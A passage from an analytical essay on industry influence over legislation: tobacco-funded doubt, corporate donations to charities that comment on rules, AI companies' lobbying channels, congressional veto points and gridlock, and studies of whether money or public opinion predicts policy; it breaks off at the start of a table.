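In December 1953, soon after researchers had produced tumours in mice by painting them with cigarette tar, the heads of the largest American cigarette companies met in New York. The next month they published a statement in more than 400 newspapers, promising to help pay for research on smoking and health. The committee they created funded real science, but much of it concerned other possible causes of disease or basic biology that was unlikely to implicate cigarettes. Meanwhile, the companies could cite the research as a sign that scientists had not settled the question. The cigarette maker Brown & Williamson wrote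 "Doubt is our product" in a 1969 document describing this strategy.

Experts' conclusions also correlated with their funding. In 1998 the health researchers Deborah Barnes and Lisa Bero examined 106 review articles on whether secondhand smoke is harmful. Thirty-nine concluded that it is not, and 29 of those had authors with ties to the tobacco industry. The industry may have sought out researchers who already doubted the danger, so the funding may not have changed anyone's mind. But a lawmaker who looked at the literature would still have seen much more disagreement than there was among independent scientists.

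Doubt is especially useful to an industry that wants no new law, because the industry only has to persuade Congress to wait for more research, not that its product is safe. In 1965, a year after the Surgeon General concluded that smoking causes lung cancer in men, Congress required a mild warning on cigarette packs. The same law barred states and federal agencies from requiring warnings in cigarette advertisements until 1969. The Food and Drug Administration did not gain clear authority over tobacco until 2009.

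Scientific doubt was only part of the reason for Congress's inaction on tobacco. Tobacco-growing states had powerful members in Congress, and tens of millions of voters smoked. But the tobacco companies' internal papers are direct evidence of the deliberate industry action that Carpenter and Moss require for a finding of capture. In 2006, a federal judge ruled that the companies had conspired for decades to deceive the public.

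### Charities that agree with their donors

Officials know that a company's comments on a proposed rule serve its own interests, so they may give more weight to a charity that says the same thing. This gives companies a reason to fund charities. When Monsanto was paying outside groups to defend its weedkiller Roundup, one of its executives recommended in a leaked email "keeping Monsanto in the background" so that people would trust the information.

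Bertrand, Bombardini and colleagues (2021), in *Hall of Mirrors*, looked for this pattern across the federal government. Agencies usually have to publish a proposed rule, then invite and consider public comments before making it final. The researchers collected most of the comments submitted from 2003 to 2016 and used tax records to trace donations from the charitable foundations of America's largest companies.

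A charity was 76 percent more likely to comment on the same rule as a company if the company's foundation had donated to it in the previous year. For example, if the chance was 1 in 100 without a recent donation, it would be about 1.8 in 100 after one. The researchers compared each company and charity with the same pair in other years. This rules out the simplest innocent explanation, that the two always have an interest in the same rules, as an oil company and an energy research group might.

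A company's and a charity's comments were also more alike when the company had recently donated to the charity, even compared with the same pair's comments at other times. The researchers checked that the charities were not using similar words to argue the opposite case. When a recent grantee had also commented, the agency's discussion of its final rule was closer to the company's comment, and the agency was more likely to cite the company.

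That last result is weaker evidence of influence than it may seem, because agencies often discuss comments they later reject. *Honest Brokers in AI Regulation* (Tran, Gueorguieva and colleagues, 2026) cites a study of 854 federal rules issued between 2017 and 2023. The study found that agencies made no accompanying change to the binding text in about two-thirds of the cases where they cited a comment.

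The donations may have bought the charities' opinions, or companies may have given to charities that happened to agree with them on an upcoming rule. Bertrand and colleagues could not fully separate the two explanations, but they point out that the second requires companies to time their donations very precisely to when a charity agrees with them.

Corporate grants to charities can give officials a false impression even when no charity changes its mind. Suppose ten charities care about a rule, five on each side, but only two on each side can afford to prepare a comment. If a company pays for the other three opponents to comment, the agency hears from five opponents and two supporters. Officials could allow for the grants if they knew about them, but the tax records are hard to search and the charities usually don't have to mention the money.

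The evidence above concerns agencies, where comments leave a written record. The evidence on Congress is thinner. In *Tax-Exempt Lobbying* (2020), Bertrand, Bombardini and two of the same colleagues estimated that 6.3 percent of corporate charitable giving may be politically motivated, which would be two and a half times what companies give through PACs. Corporate foundations gave more in a congressional district when its representative sat on committees that mattered to the company. A study by Lorenz, cited in *Hall of Mirrors*, suggests why a lawmaker might care who else supports a company's position. From 2005 to 2014, committees were more likely to consider a bill when the coalition lobbying for it represented a wide variety of interests. The coalition's size and its members' PAC contributions made no apparent difference.

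### What Congress lost in 1995

Lawmakers can better resist one-sided information if they have their own experts. Congress created the Office of Technology Assessment in 1972 to study scientific and technical questions for its committees, under a board with equal numbers of Republicans and Democrats. The office cost a little over $20 million a year in its last years and produced about 750 studies in all. In 1983, for example, it reported that very little scientific evidence supported using lie detectors to screen job applicants. Five years later, Congress barred most private employers from using them that way.

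Republicans won control of Congress in the 1994 elections and cut off funding for the Office of Technology Assessment the following year. They wanted to shrink Congress's own budget, and critics said the office's studies took too long and repeated work done elsewhere. House Republicans cut committee staff by about a third at the same time. The closure looks like ordinary budget politics rather than industry capture, but it left Congress more dependent on outsiders.

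Suppose a company tells committee staff that a safety feature required by a bill is technically impossible. The Office of Technology Assessment could have assigned engineers to check the claim. A committee aide with a law degree and a dozen other bills to follow can ask a rival company or an advocacy group, or accept what the company says. The free research that lobbyists supply as part of their legislative subsidy is more useful to an office that can't do its own.

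Since the Office of Technology Assessment closed, Congress has still had technical advice from the Congressional Research Service and from GAO, which set up a larger team to assess new technologies in 2019. Expert advice also did not guarantee action while the office was open. It published a study of privacy and computerised records in 1986, but Congress passed no general privacy law in the nine years before the office closed. Losing the office could plausibly lead Congress to write technology laws badly or trust companies too much, but it is a weaker explanation for passing no law at all.

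### What insiders say about AI companies

For *How Do AI Companies “Fine-Tune” Policy?*, Wei, Ezell and colleagues conducted 17 interviews with AI policy experts in January and February 2024 about how companies were trying to influence American policy. Four of the interviews were in Europe. The experts were current and former congressional staff, academics, and people at think tanks, advocacy groups and foundations. None worked for a company developing general-purpose AI. The interviewer showed them a list of possible channels of influence and asked which mattered most.

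| Channel | What it involves | Interviews naming it |
|---|---|---|
| Agenda-setting | Steering which problems and solutions policymakers discuss | 15 |
| Advocacy | Lobbying, private meetings, dinners and briefings | 13 |
| Academic capture | Funding researchers, or supplying the computing power they need | 10 |
| Information management | Withholding awkward facts and promoting helpful ones | 9 |
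| Status | Officials' deference to technical experts and famous executives | 7 |
| Media capture | Sponsored articles, joint events and ties to journalists | 7 |

Companies set the agenda partly by telling lawmakers that regulation would make the United States lose its race with China, and by publishing voluntary safety policies that might become the starting point for any law. A former congressional staffer said companies liked to argue about technical details because they knew far more about them. Another interviewee said some politicians wanted to be close to "the cool tech CEO", which is the status effect that Kwak described in banking. But no one suggested that officials identified with the AI industry, as bank regulators apparently had with banks.

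Only four interviewees named donations and gifts as an important channel. The interviews took place more than a year before Leading the Future was set up, which may explain why that number seems low after the 2026 elections. The counts reflect what a small group of experts had noticed by early 2024, so a channel that operates in private might get few mentions even if it is equally important.

Most interviewees did not think industry had captured American AI policy. They mainly feared that capture would lead to weak rules or none, and only three discussed companies using regulation against competitors. They also disagreed about what good policy would achieve, naming 14 different goals, and this disagreement makes capture hard to diagnose.

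### Counting capture in the news

In *Big AI's Regulatory Capture*, Birhane, Angius and colleagues (2026) listed 27 mechanisms of capture, from lobbying and bribery to "ethics washing", and looked for them in 100 news articles. Twenty-five came from a collection that researchers had shared with one another. The other 75 were Reuters stories published between late 2023 and early 2025, around three international AI summits and the final negotiations over the European Union's AI Act.

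Two members of the team independently labelled each article. They chose exactly the same mechanisms for 21 articles, some of the same for 44 and none of the same for 35. They then discussed every disagreement and agreed on labels. The low initial agreement suggests that another team could read the same articles and produce quite different totals.

The researchers found 249 instances. The most common categories were influence over public debate and knowledge, and what they call "elusion of law." The main mechanisms of elusion were disregarding existing laws (17 percent, apparently of articles) and interpreting them in contentious ways (14 percent). Almost half of the articles contained an argument that the researchers thought served to justify capture. The most common was that regulation stifles innovation, followed by complaints about red tape and appeals to the national interest.

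These totals depend heavily on which articles the team read. Lobbying appeared in 40 percent of the articles that researchers had collected and 3 percent of those from Reuters, while the revolving door appeared in 24 percent and 5 percent, respectively. Reuters reporters write about what companies say and do in public, and private meetings with committee aides rarely become news stories. So the study is a better guide to what journalists report than to which methods companies use most.

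Some of the labels also define capture too broadly. A company that ignores copyright law may be behaving badly, but doing so does not in itself change what lawmakers believe. An executive who says regulation will slow innovation may be sincere, and may sometimes be right. Birhane and colleagues say that their study does not measure how much capture occurs or what causes it, although they also urge policymakers to treat it as an emergency.

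Interviews and news reports can establish that companies have contact with congressional staffers, for example at company dinners. But a staffer who attended a dinner can't know what a bill would have said if the dinner hadn't happened. To find that out, researchers would need something like drafts of the bill from before and after the contact, or a comparison with similar offices that had no contact.

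### Why officials need the industry's knowledge

Companies often know things that officials need to know. A rule on testing AI systems may be useless if the officials who write it do not understand how companies build and test them. Wei and colleagues accept that this makes some industry participation both inevitable and desirable. CFA Institute, an investment-industry body, describes a similar dependence in finance in its report *Corrupt or Collaborative* and admits that it is hard to say objectively whether such relationships are essential or corrupting.

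Tran and colleagues cite a survey of 115 former EPA regulators, who especially appreciated comments with data and technical recommendations. The survey is reasonable evidence that officials want this information, but it does not show that the resulting rules worked better.

Tran and colleagues examined who provides evidence on AI by analysing 2,664 substantial comments on 40 federal proposals and requests for information. They used a language model to find the sources each comment cited. Businesses cited less evidence than other groups in comments of the same length, while universities, governments and civil society groups cited significantly more research and legal sources. This counts against the theory that companies win by overwhelming agencies with technical material, at least in public comments. It also weakens the claim that officials must rely on companies for research.

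However, citations do not capture everything companies know. An engineer who explains how her company tests a model may be giving an agency unpublished information. Her company can also share only the results that help its case, and it can do so in private meetings, which the study did not cover.

The Office of Technology Assessment dealt with this problem by putting industry experts on advisory panels alongside academics and public-interest groups, while its own staff wrote the report. Companies could correct technical mistakes, but the other panelists knew the subject well enough to challenge them. Since 2023, technology companies have also helped fund technically trained staff in Congress. The former staffer whom Wei and colleagues interviewed said that extra technical expertise sometimes made offices less likely to choose the most extreme forms of regulation. Those staff may have spotted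 rules that would not have worked, or they may have brought the industry's assumptions with them. An office with no other engineer to ask would have trouble telling which.

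## How bills are stopped inside Congress

Before a bill becomes law, it has to get past several veto points, which are stages at which one person or group can stop it. An industry that wants no new law may need only one of those people or groups to have doubts, so it does not have to change what most lawmakers believe.

### From subcommittee to signature

| Stage | Who can stop the bill | How |
|---|---|---|
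| House subcommittee | Its chair | Never holds a hearing |
| House committee | Its chair, or a majority of its members | Leaves the bill off the agenda, or votes it down |
| House floor | The Speaker and majority leader, or a majority of the House | Never schedule a vote, or vote no |
| Senate committee | Its chair, or a majority of its members | As in the House |
| Senate schedule | The majority leader | Gives the time to other bills |
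| Filibuster | 41 senators | Refuse to end debate |
| Agreement on one text | Leaders or negotiators from either chamber | Never settle on identical wording |
| Signature | The president, unless two-thirds of both chambers object | Vetoes the bill |

Most bills die in committee, as most of the energy policies in Kang's study did. A chair can serve for many years, as John Dingell, an ally of Detroit's car makers, did on the House committee that handled car regulation. A majority of the House can force a bill out of committee by signing a petition, but members of the majority party rarely want to defy their leaders in public.

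Party leaders then choose which of the surviving bills get a vote, a power known as agenda control. House leaders used it in 2024 to keep the Kids Online Safety Act from a vote, as they have with other technology bills. The Senate majority leader has less control over the schedule because the Senate does most of its business by unanimous consent, and a single senator who objects can turn an hour's work into several days. Unfinished bills expire at the end of each two-year Congress, so opponents who cannot defeat a bill may only need to delay it until then.

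Lawmakers introduced roughly 9,000 bills in each of the two Congresses between 1999 and 2002. In *Goals, Salience, and the Nature of Advocacy*, Hojnacki, Baumgartner and colleagues (2006) count 465 substantive laws from the first and 300 from the second, or about 5 and 3 percent of the bills introduced. Passing a bill is somewhat easier than those rates suggest, because many bills duplicate one another and sponsors introduce some only to make a point.

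Suppose a bill has an 80 percent chance of surviving each of the eight stages. Its chance of becoming law is 0.8 to the eighth power, or about 17 percent. If an industry can lower the chance at one stage to 40 percent, perhaps by winning over one committee chair, the overall chance falls by half, to about 8 percent.

Supporters can't achieve nearly as much at a single stage. Making one stage certain would raise the bill's chance of passing only from 17 to 21 percent. To offset the hostile chair, they would have to raise the odds at all seven other stages from 80 to 88 percent. Blocking a bill therefore usually takes much less effort than passing one.

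The calculation unrealistically assumes that the outcome at one stage has no bearing on the next. Suppose instead that half of all bills have a 95 percent chance at every stage, because the president and party leaders want them, and the other half have a 65 percent chance. The average chance at each stage is still 80 percent, but about 35 percent of bills now pass, nearly all of them from the favoured half, because eight veto points are a much smaller obstacle to a bill that powerful people support at every stage.

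### Issues that never come up

In *Two Faces of Power* (1962), the political scientists Peter Bachrach and Morton Baratz criticised colleagues who judged power by who won open disputes. They argued that a group also has power if it can limit politics to issues that don't threaten it. One of their examples was a professor who privately resolves to attack a university policy at a faculty meeting but then sits in silence. He may be afraid of looking disloyal or expect to lose.

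If someone at a meeting keeps a complaint to himself, the minutes look the same as if he had none. Researchers can sometimes get around this problem by comparing similar places. In *The Un-Politics of Air Pollution* (1971), Matthew Crenson compared two neighbouring steel cities in Indiana. East Chicago, which had several steel companies, acted against air pollution in 1949, but Gary, which U.S. Steel dominated, waited until 1962. Crenson thought U.S. Steel's importance to Gary had kept the issue quiet without much effort by the company. Gary also had a stronger party organisation, so U.S. Steel may not fully explain the delay.

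Hojnacki and colleagues found that an issue can stall in Congress without organised opposition. By 2000, dozens of civil rights groups had formed coalitions against racial bias in criminal justice and published research on it. The press ran 37 stories on the issue, compared with a median of 16 for the other issues in the study, but no one in Congress introduced a major bill. "The opposition is everywhere, so strong that it doesn't need to be organized," one advocate said. The advocate was talking mainly about politicians who wanted to look tough on crime, not about an industry, so an issue's absence from the agenda is not in itself a sign of corporate power.

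### The gridlock interval

In *Pivotal Politics* (1998), Keith Krehbiel explained how an existing policy can also survive when it is widely discussed, most lawmakers want to change it and nobody lobbies to keep it.

A simple model of Senate voting ranks the 100 senators from 1 on the far left to 100 on the far right and gives each policy a position on the same scale. Senators vote for whichever policy is closer to their own position. In this example, the president is at about 85.

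Suppose the 100 senators are numbered from left to right, and policies are placed on the same scale. If the existing policy is at 60 and a bill would move it to 50, senators 1 to 54 prefer the bill. They are a majority, but ending a filibuster takes 60 votes. The president would also veto the bill, and overriding a veto takes 67. If the existing policy is instead at 45 and a bill would move it to 51, 52 senators and the president prefer the bill, but the 48 senators on the left can filibuster it.

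With this president, a move to the left needs the support of the 67th senator, and a move to the right needs the support of the 41st. Existing policies between those two senators are in the gridlock interval, which means no proposal can replace them because some lawmaker whose consent is necessary prefers the existing policy. A policy at 30 is outside the interval. A bill to move it to 50 would get exactly 60 votes, from senators 41 to 100, and the president would sign it.

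Elections change less than voters might expect. If a president on the left takes office and the Senate stays the same, the gridlock interval moves to between the 34th and 60th senators. Congress can then replace policies that fall between the positions of the 60th and 67th senators, but it still can't replace those between the 41st and 60th.

An industry does not need to lobby for a policy well inside the interval. Lobbying matters more near the edges. The bill to replace the policy at 30 has no votes to spare, so its opponents could stop it by changing one senator's mind.

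Krehbiel's model leaves out committees and party leaders, and it assumes that every dispute fits on one line from left to right. If the 91 senators who voted for the Kids Online Safety Act sincerely supported it, existing policy was far outside the gridlock interval, and the model would predict a new law. The bill did not become law, so something outside the model can stop a bill that hardly anyone votes against.

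### The telephone tax that nobody defended

In 1898 Congress put a luxury tax on telephone service to help pay for the Spanish-American War. A century later, Americans were still paying 3 percent on their phone bills. *Lobbying and Policy Change* (Baumgartner, Berry and colleagues, 2009) describes a campaign that seemed to have every advantage in trying to abolish the tax.

Telephone companies paid for the campaign for repeal. They disliked collecting the tax, gave generously to candidates, and hired a lobbying firm headed by a former White House counsel. They also recruited consumer groups and organisations representing Mexican Americans, who said the tax fell heavily on their members because of the long-distance calls those members made. Nearly 100 groups joined. The government had a budget surplus, and no organised group opposed repeal. On 25 May 2000 the House passed the bill with only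 two votes against it.

Senate leaders had other priorities and left the bill until the end of August, when little time remained before the elections. In October its supporters tried to attach it to the Treasury funding bill, but President Clinton vetoed that bill for unrelated reasons. By the next Congress the surplus had disappeared, and the repeal died in committee.

Leech, Baumgartner and colleagues add in *Does Money Buy Power?* (2007) that the companies later won a partial victory outside Congress. Several federal courts ruled that the tax could not legally apply to long-distance calls as companies then billed them. The Internal Revenue Service stopped collecting it on long-distance, wireless and bundled services and offered credits for the previous three years, but the tax on local service remained.

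The best explanation for why Congress failed to repeal the tax is the design of Congress combined with the low priority of repeal. Almost every senator might have preferred repeal to the existing tax, but that was not enough to get it onto a crowded schedule. Repeal would also have cost the government revenue, which became a more serious objection once the surplus was gone. Industry pressure cannot explain the failure, because the industry wanted repeal. Disagreement among members is not a good explanation either, at least in the House.

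### What happened to 98 issues

The telephone tax was one of 98 issues that Baumgartner and colleagues followed to see how often lobbying succeeds and whether money explains the results. Earlier researchers had mostly studied famous cases or bills that reached a vote, both of which are unusual.

The researchers drew organisations at random from lobbying disclosure reports, giving the most active ones the best chance of selection. They asked an in-house lobbyist at each organisation which federal issue he or she had worked on most recently. The answers ranged from permanent trade relations with China to how a federal health programme paid social workers in nursing homes. The researchers interviewed more than 300 lobbyists and officials between 1999 and 2002 and tracked each issue for about four years.

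The researchers defined a side as everyone who wanted the same outcome, whether or not they worked together. There were 214 sides, and 60 of the issues had exactly two sides. About 40 percent of the 2,221 advocates were government officials. For the more than 1,200 outside organisations, the researchers collected data on lobbying spending, campaign contributions, membership, financial assets and the number of former officials lobbying for them. They added up each side's resources and counted its allies in government.

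| Outcome | Issues after two years | Issues after four years |
|---|---|---|
| No change in policy | 68 | 58 |
| Modest change | 13 | 13 |
| Significant change | 17 | 27 |

Policies usually stayed the same, but those that changed tended to change a lot. The Environmental Protection Agency, for instance, cut the amount of sulphur it allowed in petrol by 90 percent after years of stability. The possibility of such a large change gives companies a reason to keep paying lobbyists even when nothing seems to be happening.

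The side with more money won about half the time.

| Resource | Issues compared | How often the side with more of it won |
|---|---|---|
| Former officials working as lobbyists | 40 | 55 percent |
| Members | 64 | 53 percent |
| Lobbying spending | 64 | 52 percent |
| Campaign contributions | 64 | 47 percent |
| Allies in the White House or party leadership | 31 | 45 percent |

None of these results was statistically significant. Baumgartner and colleagues offer two main reasons. One is that a strong campaign provokes a strong response, so wealthy groups often face wealthy opponents. The other is that rich and poor groups are frequently on the same side, as the telephone companies and consumer groups were, so they win or lose together.

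Only 19 of the 98 issues had a large imbalance in overall resources. Supporters of change had the advantage on 12 of these, and policy changed on five, almost exactly the overall rate. Defenders of existing policy had the advantage on the other seven, and policy changed on one. Money may be more effective at preventing change than at producing it, but with only seven issues, a result this favorable to defenders would occur by chance about one time in seven.

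Money had a larger effect in a statistical model that controlled for other influences. The model estimated that defenders of existing policy had a 76 percent chance of complete success after two years if they were fairly poor relative to their opponents, and a 94 percent chance if they were fairly rich. For challengers, the same difference in resources raised the chance of change from 17 to 32 percent. Baumgartner and colleagues call the effect on defenders somewhat modest, but it cuts their risk of falling short by three-quarters. Both effects were weaker after four years, and the effect for challengers had almost disappeared.

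The president mattered more. Defenders of existing policy had an 88 percent chance of preserving it for two years if the administration was not pushing for change, but only a 29 percent chance if it was. A president can press agencies, committee chairs and party leaders at the same time, which lobbyists can rarely do. But presidents may also prefer to back proposals that are already likely to pass, so some of the difference may reflect their choice of proposals rather than their power.

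### Does the study underestimate industry?

Existing policy may reflect an industry's earlier victories. Baumgartner and colleagues make this point themselves, using student loans as an example. At the time, banks earned fees on loans that the federal government promised to repay if students did not. The banks did not need anything new from Congress, so a study of policy changes would show them having little influence even if they had designed the whole system.

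This objection needs some adjustment for new technologies. A company that invents a product before Congress has regulated it gets the policy it wants without lobbying. The company then has the advantage of defending existing policy, but the absence of a law is not evidence that it lobbied successfully in the past.

The study's sample could not include issues that no lobbyist was working on. A review for the Cato Institute notes that the concerns of poor people were largely absent from the sampled issues. If an industry had discouraged everyone from raising a subject, the study would miss that industry's greatest success, as Bachrach and Baratz would have predicted. Lobbyists could also have withheld issues they wanted to keep private, though the researchers found them very open.

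Votes and final outcomes also may not show changes in lawmakers' effort. One lobbyist complained to the researchers that a close ally in Congress, who had voted against a bill as the lobbyist wanted, had refused to pressure colleagues. The lobbyist thought the ally was trying to raise money from business, particularly technology companies. This is one person's interpretation, but it fits Hall and Deardorff's argument that lobbying mainly affects how hard lawmakers work.

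Business also had an advantage on issues that drew no opposition. On the political science website Good Authority, Hojnacki and three colleagues report that a later analysis of the same 98 issues found business and citizen groups did equally well when they faced opposition. When business had no opponents, it often got what it wanted, such as money for Army helicopters. Citizen groups without opponents were more likely to be ignored by policymakers. The unopposed requests may not be comparable, however, because buying helicopters the Army already uses is easier than reforming criminal justice.

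Many issues attract little lobbying. Baumgartner and Leech (2001), in *Interest Niches and Policy Bandwagons*, examined 137 issues and found that the 5 percent with the most lobbying accounted for more than 45 percent of the total, while the half with the least accounted for less than 3 percent. A small clause in a technology bill may therefore get very little attention from anyone except the companies it affects.

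Some reviewers questioned whether the study had found gridlock. Yackee (2010) asked whether policy change on 40 percent of issues within four years was evidence of a bias toward existing policy or of frequent change. The Progressive Policy Institute suggested that the figure might have passed 50 percent over a longer period. Both objections are reasonable, but lobbyists tend to work on issues where policy has some chance of changing, so the rate for everything people want from Congress must be lower.

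A longer follow-up could help settle this. Pfaff, Baumgartner and colleagues return to the 98 issues in *"Lobbying and Policy Change" 20 years later* to ask whether the winners are still winning and whether business has gained on citizen groups. Their abstract doesn't give results.

Newer research has found clearer signs of influence. *How Lobbying Matters* (2025), a review in a political science journal, concludes that lobbyists exchange money for access and influence, change officials' positions by giving them information, and succeed more often when they mobilise citizens or build coalitions. The 98 issues are still good evidence that the richer side does not reliably win, but weaker evidence that money makes no difference, especially for a side that only wants to preserve the status quo.

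### Is it easier to lobby against a bill?

If blocking a bill is easier than passing one, lobbyists should get better results when they oppose a proposal. The political scientist Amy McKay argued in a 2012 article on negative lobbying that they do. *Informational lobbying theory and effectiveness*, a review of the research, also concludes that a dollar spent against a proposal achieves more than a dollar spent for it, but with only 70 percent confidence. Kang's energy study suggested the same, though her estimate was imprecise.

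A later study by McKay and Brian Webb, *Presidential Position-Taking, Presidential Success, and Interest Group Activity* (2018), found less support for the idea. It used interviews conducted in 1983 and 1984 with 776 lobbyists about 77 proposals on agriculture, energy, health and labour, and compared the number of lobbyists on each side of a proposal with whether the government adopted it. Proposals did slightly better with more supporters and slightly worse with more opponents, but neither relationship was statistically significant.

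The president's position again made a large difference. A typical proposal had an 18 percent chance of adoption if the president opposed it, 50 percent if he took no position and 81 percent if he supported it. Lobbyists on both sides worked harder on issues where the president had spoken, so their efforts may have partly cancelled each other out. McKay and Webb studied only 77 proposals, so they could also have missed a moderate effect of lobbying.

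The evidence is better that opponents of a policy change can do less work than its supporters. Hojnacki and colleagues found that defenders of existing policy used far fewer tactics than challengers did. Defenders often concentrated on raising doubts, for example by saying that a proposal would cost too much or have unintended effects. No defender in the study's 98 cases did nothing and was then surprised by a policy change. Defenders can apparently wait to act until a proposal becomes a serious threat.

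### Must-pass bills

Congress can hardly avoid passing some bills, such as the annual defence bill and the bills that fund the government. Lawmakers attach other measures to these must-pass bills to skip stages where the measures would otherwise fail. The solar tax credit in Kang's study became law this way, as part of the financial rescue bill.

In the eight-stage example, a measure added to a must-pass bill, such as the defence budget, during the final negotiations would have only two stages left. With an 80 percent chance of passing each stage, its chance of becoming law would be 64 percent instead of 17 percent. The real odds could be better, because a lawmaker who dislikes the measure would have to vote against the whole bill to stop it. The president faces the same choice, since he cannot veto one clause and sign the rest.

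Supporters who want to attach a measure to a larger bill first have to persuade whoever controls that bill, usually a few committee and party leaders. Those leaders can also take a measure out. During the period that Baumgartner and colleagues studied, a trade bill that was likely to pass included a provision to help African countries obtain cheap AIDS drugs. Congress dropped the provision, and Clinton then put the policy into effect by executive order. Even a must-pass bill can be vetoed. Clinton vetoed a Treasury funding bill that would have repealed a tax the telephone companies opposed, and Congress eventually funded the Treasury without repealing the tax.

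Budget reconciliation, a special procedure for taxes and spending, is another way around the filibuster because it needs only a simple majority in the Senate. But its rules exclude provisions whose effect on the budget is merely incidental, so most regulation cannot pass this way.

Industries and their critics both use these shortcuts. Companies that want Congress to act, such as those seeking federal preemption of state AI laws, have tried to attach their proposals to larger bills. Companies that want Congress to do nothing have to watch every large bill for unwelcome additions, which makes blocking legislation more expensive than it first appears.

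### How lobbying and gridlock work together

Gridlock can also protect the public from industry. In *The Case for Gridlock*, which the Cato review also discusses, Marcus Ethridge argues that interest groups find it harder to win special favours when a proposal has to get through a divided Congress, and that they do better with agencies. The failure of the telephone companies' campaign supports his claim about Congress. An industry that wants a subsidy or a barrier against competitors faces the same eight stages as a consumer group that wants a safety law.

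But veto points protect only against industries that need a new law. When companies want to prevent one, as in corrosive capture, each veto point gives them another chance to stop it. They can direct their legislative subsidy to an ally who already controls one of these stages. Their influence then depends on the structure of Congress, so a complete explanation has to include both.

The structure also makes lobbying's effect harder to see. Suppose an industry can halve a bill's chances at one stage, as in the earlier example. In a legislature with three stages, where a bill normally has an 80 percent chance of clearing each one, lobbying would reduce the number of bills that passed from 51 in 100 to 26. With eight stages, it would reduce the number from 17 to 8. The industry would have stopped half of the bills that would otherwise have passed, but 83 of the 92 bills that failed would have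 failed without any lobbying.

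## When public attention defeats an industry

When an industry needs only one friendly committee chair to stop a bill, it can succeed more easily if hardly anyone is watching the chair. Once voters pay attention, the chair may have to explain the delay in public, and party leaders have more reason to schedule a vote.

In *The Semi-Sovereign People* (1960), the political scientist E. E. Schattschneider argued that the outcome of a conflict depends largely on which bystanders join it. Suppose 12 people on one side of a dispute are beating 8 on the other. If 100 bystanders join in and split 55 to 45 in favour of the losing side, that side wins 63 to 57. The losers therefore have good reason to publicise the fight, and the winners to keep it private. The bystanders might side with the winners instead, but the losers would probably have lost without them anyway.

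Culpepper argues in *Quiet Politics and Business Power* (2011) that "business power goes down as political salience goes up" (final chapter, *Business Power and Democratic Politics*). Salience is how much attention the public pays to an issue. When it is low, corporate managers usually get the rules they want, because they lobby better than their critics and lawmakers defer to their expertise. He gives much less weight to campaign donations. When salience is high, politicians worry more about voters, and the managers' advantages lose much of their value.

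Culpepper's main evidence concerns hostile takeovers, in which a buyer takes control of a company against its managers' wishes. Takeovers can lead to large layoffs, but few voters keep up with takeover rules. In France, Germany, the Netherlands and Japan, political parties mostly left the issue alone, and organised managers shaped the rules. He contrasts takeovers with executive pay, which is much easier to understand and to be angry about. The comparison supports his theory, though managers may also fight harder to keep control of their companies than to prevent any particular pay rule.

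Schattschneider would expect publicity to help a company that is trying to change a law and losing, while Culpepper would expect publicity to hurt it.

### Does attention help challengers?

*Advocacy Behavior and Conflict Expansion in Policy Debates* (Hojnacki, Baumgartner and colleagues, 2008) tested Schattschneider's idea on the 98 issues from *Lobbying and Policy Change*. It ranked the issues by how much coverage each received in Congress and the media, then compared the top third with the bottom third.

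| Sides that fully achieved their goal within two years | Least-noticed issues | Most-noticed issues |
|---|---|---|
| Defenders of existing policy | 75 percent (18 of 24) | 62 percent (18 of 29) |
| Challengers | 14 percent (5 of 35) | 24 percent (13 of 55) |

Both differences are in the direction Schattschneider predicted, but with so few sides, chance could easily have produced either one. The challengers' gain also nearly disappears if partial successes count, since 26 percent of them got at least something on the least-noticed issues and 27 percent did on the most-noticed ones. Attention may not have caused either difference, because journalists and lawmakers tend to follow proposals that already have some chance of passing.

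The study has clearer evidence about who defends existing policy. Business groups acting alone made up 11 of the 24 defending sides on the least-noticed issues, but only 6 of the 29 on the most-noticed. Defenders also worked harder on issues that drew more attention. The share who contacted ordinary members of Congress or their staff rose from 56 to 83 percent, and the share who made an optimistic case for existing policy, instead of only criticising the alternative, rose from 26 to 46 percent. Defending the status quo seems to take more effort when an issue gets attention, though the defenders still usually win.

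### Whose opinions predict policy?

If politicians respond to voters on visible issues, policy should follow public opinion at least on the questions that pollsters think worth asking. Martin Gilens and Benjamin Page tested this in *Testing Theories of American Politics* (2014), using 1,779 national survey questions from between 1981 and 2002, each about whether people favoured a proposed policy change.

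For each proposed policy change, Gilens and Page estimated support among people in the middle of the income distribution and people at the 90th percentile, whom they used to represent economic elites. They also recorded whether leading interest groups and heavily lobbying industries were for or against the change, and whether it happened within four years. In the table below, a higher number means a stronger relationship between a group's preferences and what the government did.

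| Whose preferences | Considered alone | All three considered together |
|---|---|---|
| Average citizens | 0.64 | 0.03 |
| Affluent citizens | 0.81 | 0.76 |
| Organised groups | 0.59 | 0.56 |

Average citizens' preferences predict policy fairly well on their own, but they add almost no predictive power once the model includes economic elites and organised interest groups. Gilens and Page concluded that economic elites and organised business groups have substantial independent influence, while average citizens and groups with a mass membership have little or none. Several journalists wrote that the United States was an oligarchy, but Gilens and Page had not used that word for their findings.

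Affluent and average Americans mostly want the same things, which makes it hard to separate their influence. Bashir (2015) notes that the correlation between their preferences was 0.94 in the raw data and 0.78 after Gilens and Page corrected for survey error. He simulated data with the same overlap and gave average citizens a true effect of about 0.4, more than half as large as the effect of the affluent. The method still produced an estimate of essentially zero in more than 20 percent of trials. But overlapping preferences normally make estimates less precise without pushing them toward zero, so the simulation is a reason to doubt the estimate of 0.03 for average citizens but is not evidence that their true effect is large.

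Using a simpler test, Branham, Soroka and Wlezien found in *When do the rich win* that majorities of the affluent and the middle class agreed on about 90 percent of the questions. Of the 185 questions on which they disagreed, the middle class won 87 (47 percent) and the affluent won 98 (53 percent), according to Reason's *No, the U.S. Is Not an Oligarchy*. That gap is small enough to be chance. In a later version of the paper, Branham and colleagues found that the wins of the affluent did not consistently move policy in a conservative direction.

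Gilens and Page replied to their critics in 2016 and stood by their finding. Their argument depends on the difference between getting the policy you want and causing it. If the government listened only to the affluent, the middle class would still get its way whenever the two groups agreed, which Gilens and Page call "democracy by coincidence." This answers the point about frequent agreement well, but it does not explain why the affluent did so little better when the groups disagreed. Counting wins is a crude test, however, because it treats a 51 to 49 percent disagreement the same as an 80 to 20 percent one.

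Peter Enns thinks the middle class can get roughly the policies it wants even when its level of support for them differs from that of the affluent. Suppose 80 percent of the middle class and 70 percent of the affluent support one proposal, while 30 and 20 percent support another. The groups differ by ten points on both, but a government that followed the majority of either group would pass the first and reject the second. In *Relative Policy Support and Coincidental Representation*, Enns found that policy on such issues ended up about where it would if lawmakers represented the middle class and ignored the affluent.

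His newer objection concerns Gilens's earlier work, which looked only at proposals where the groups' support differed. Gelman (2026) discusses the objection with Enns in *Is government policy actually "virtually unrelated..."*, where a reader's comment suggests a simple example in which the government gives the rich and the poor equal weight.

| Proposal | Support among the poor | Support among the rich | Chance of passing |
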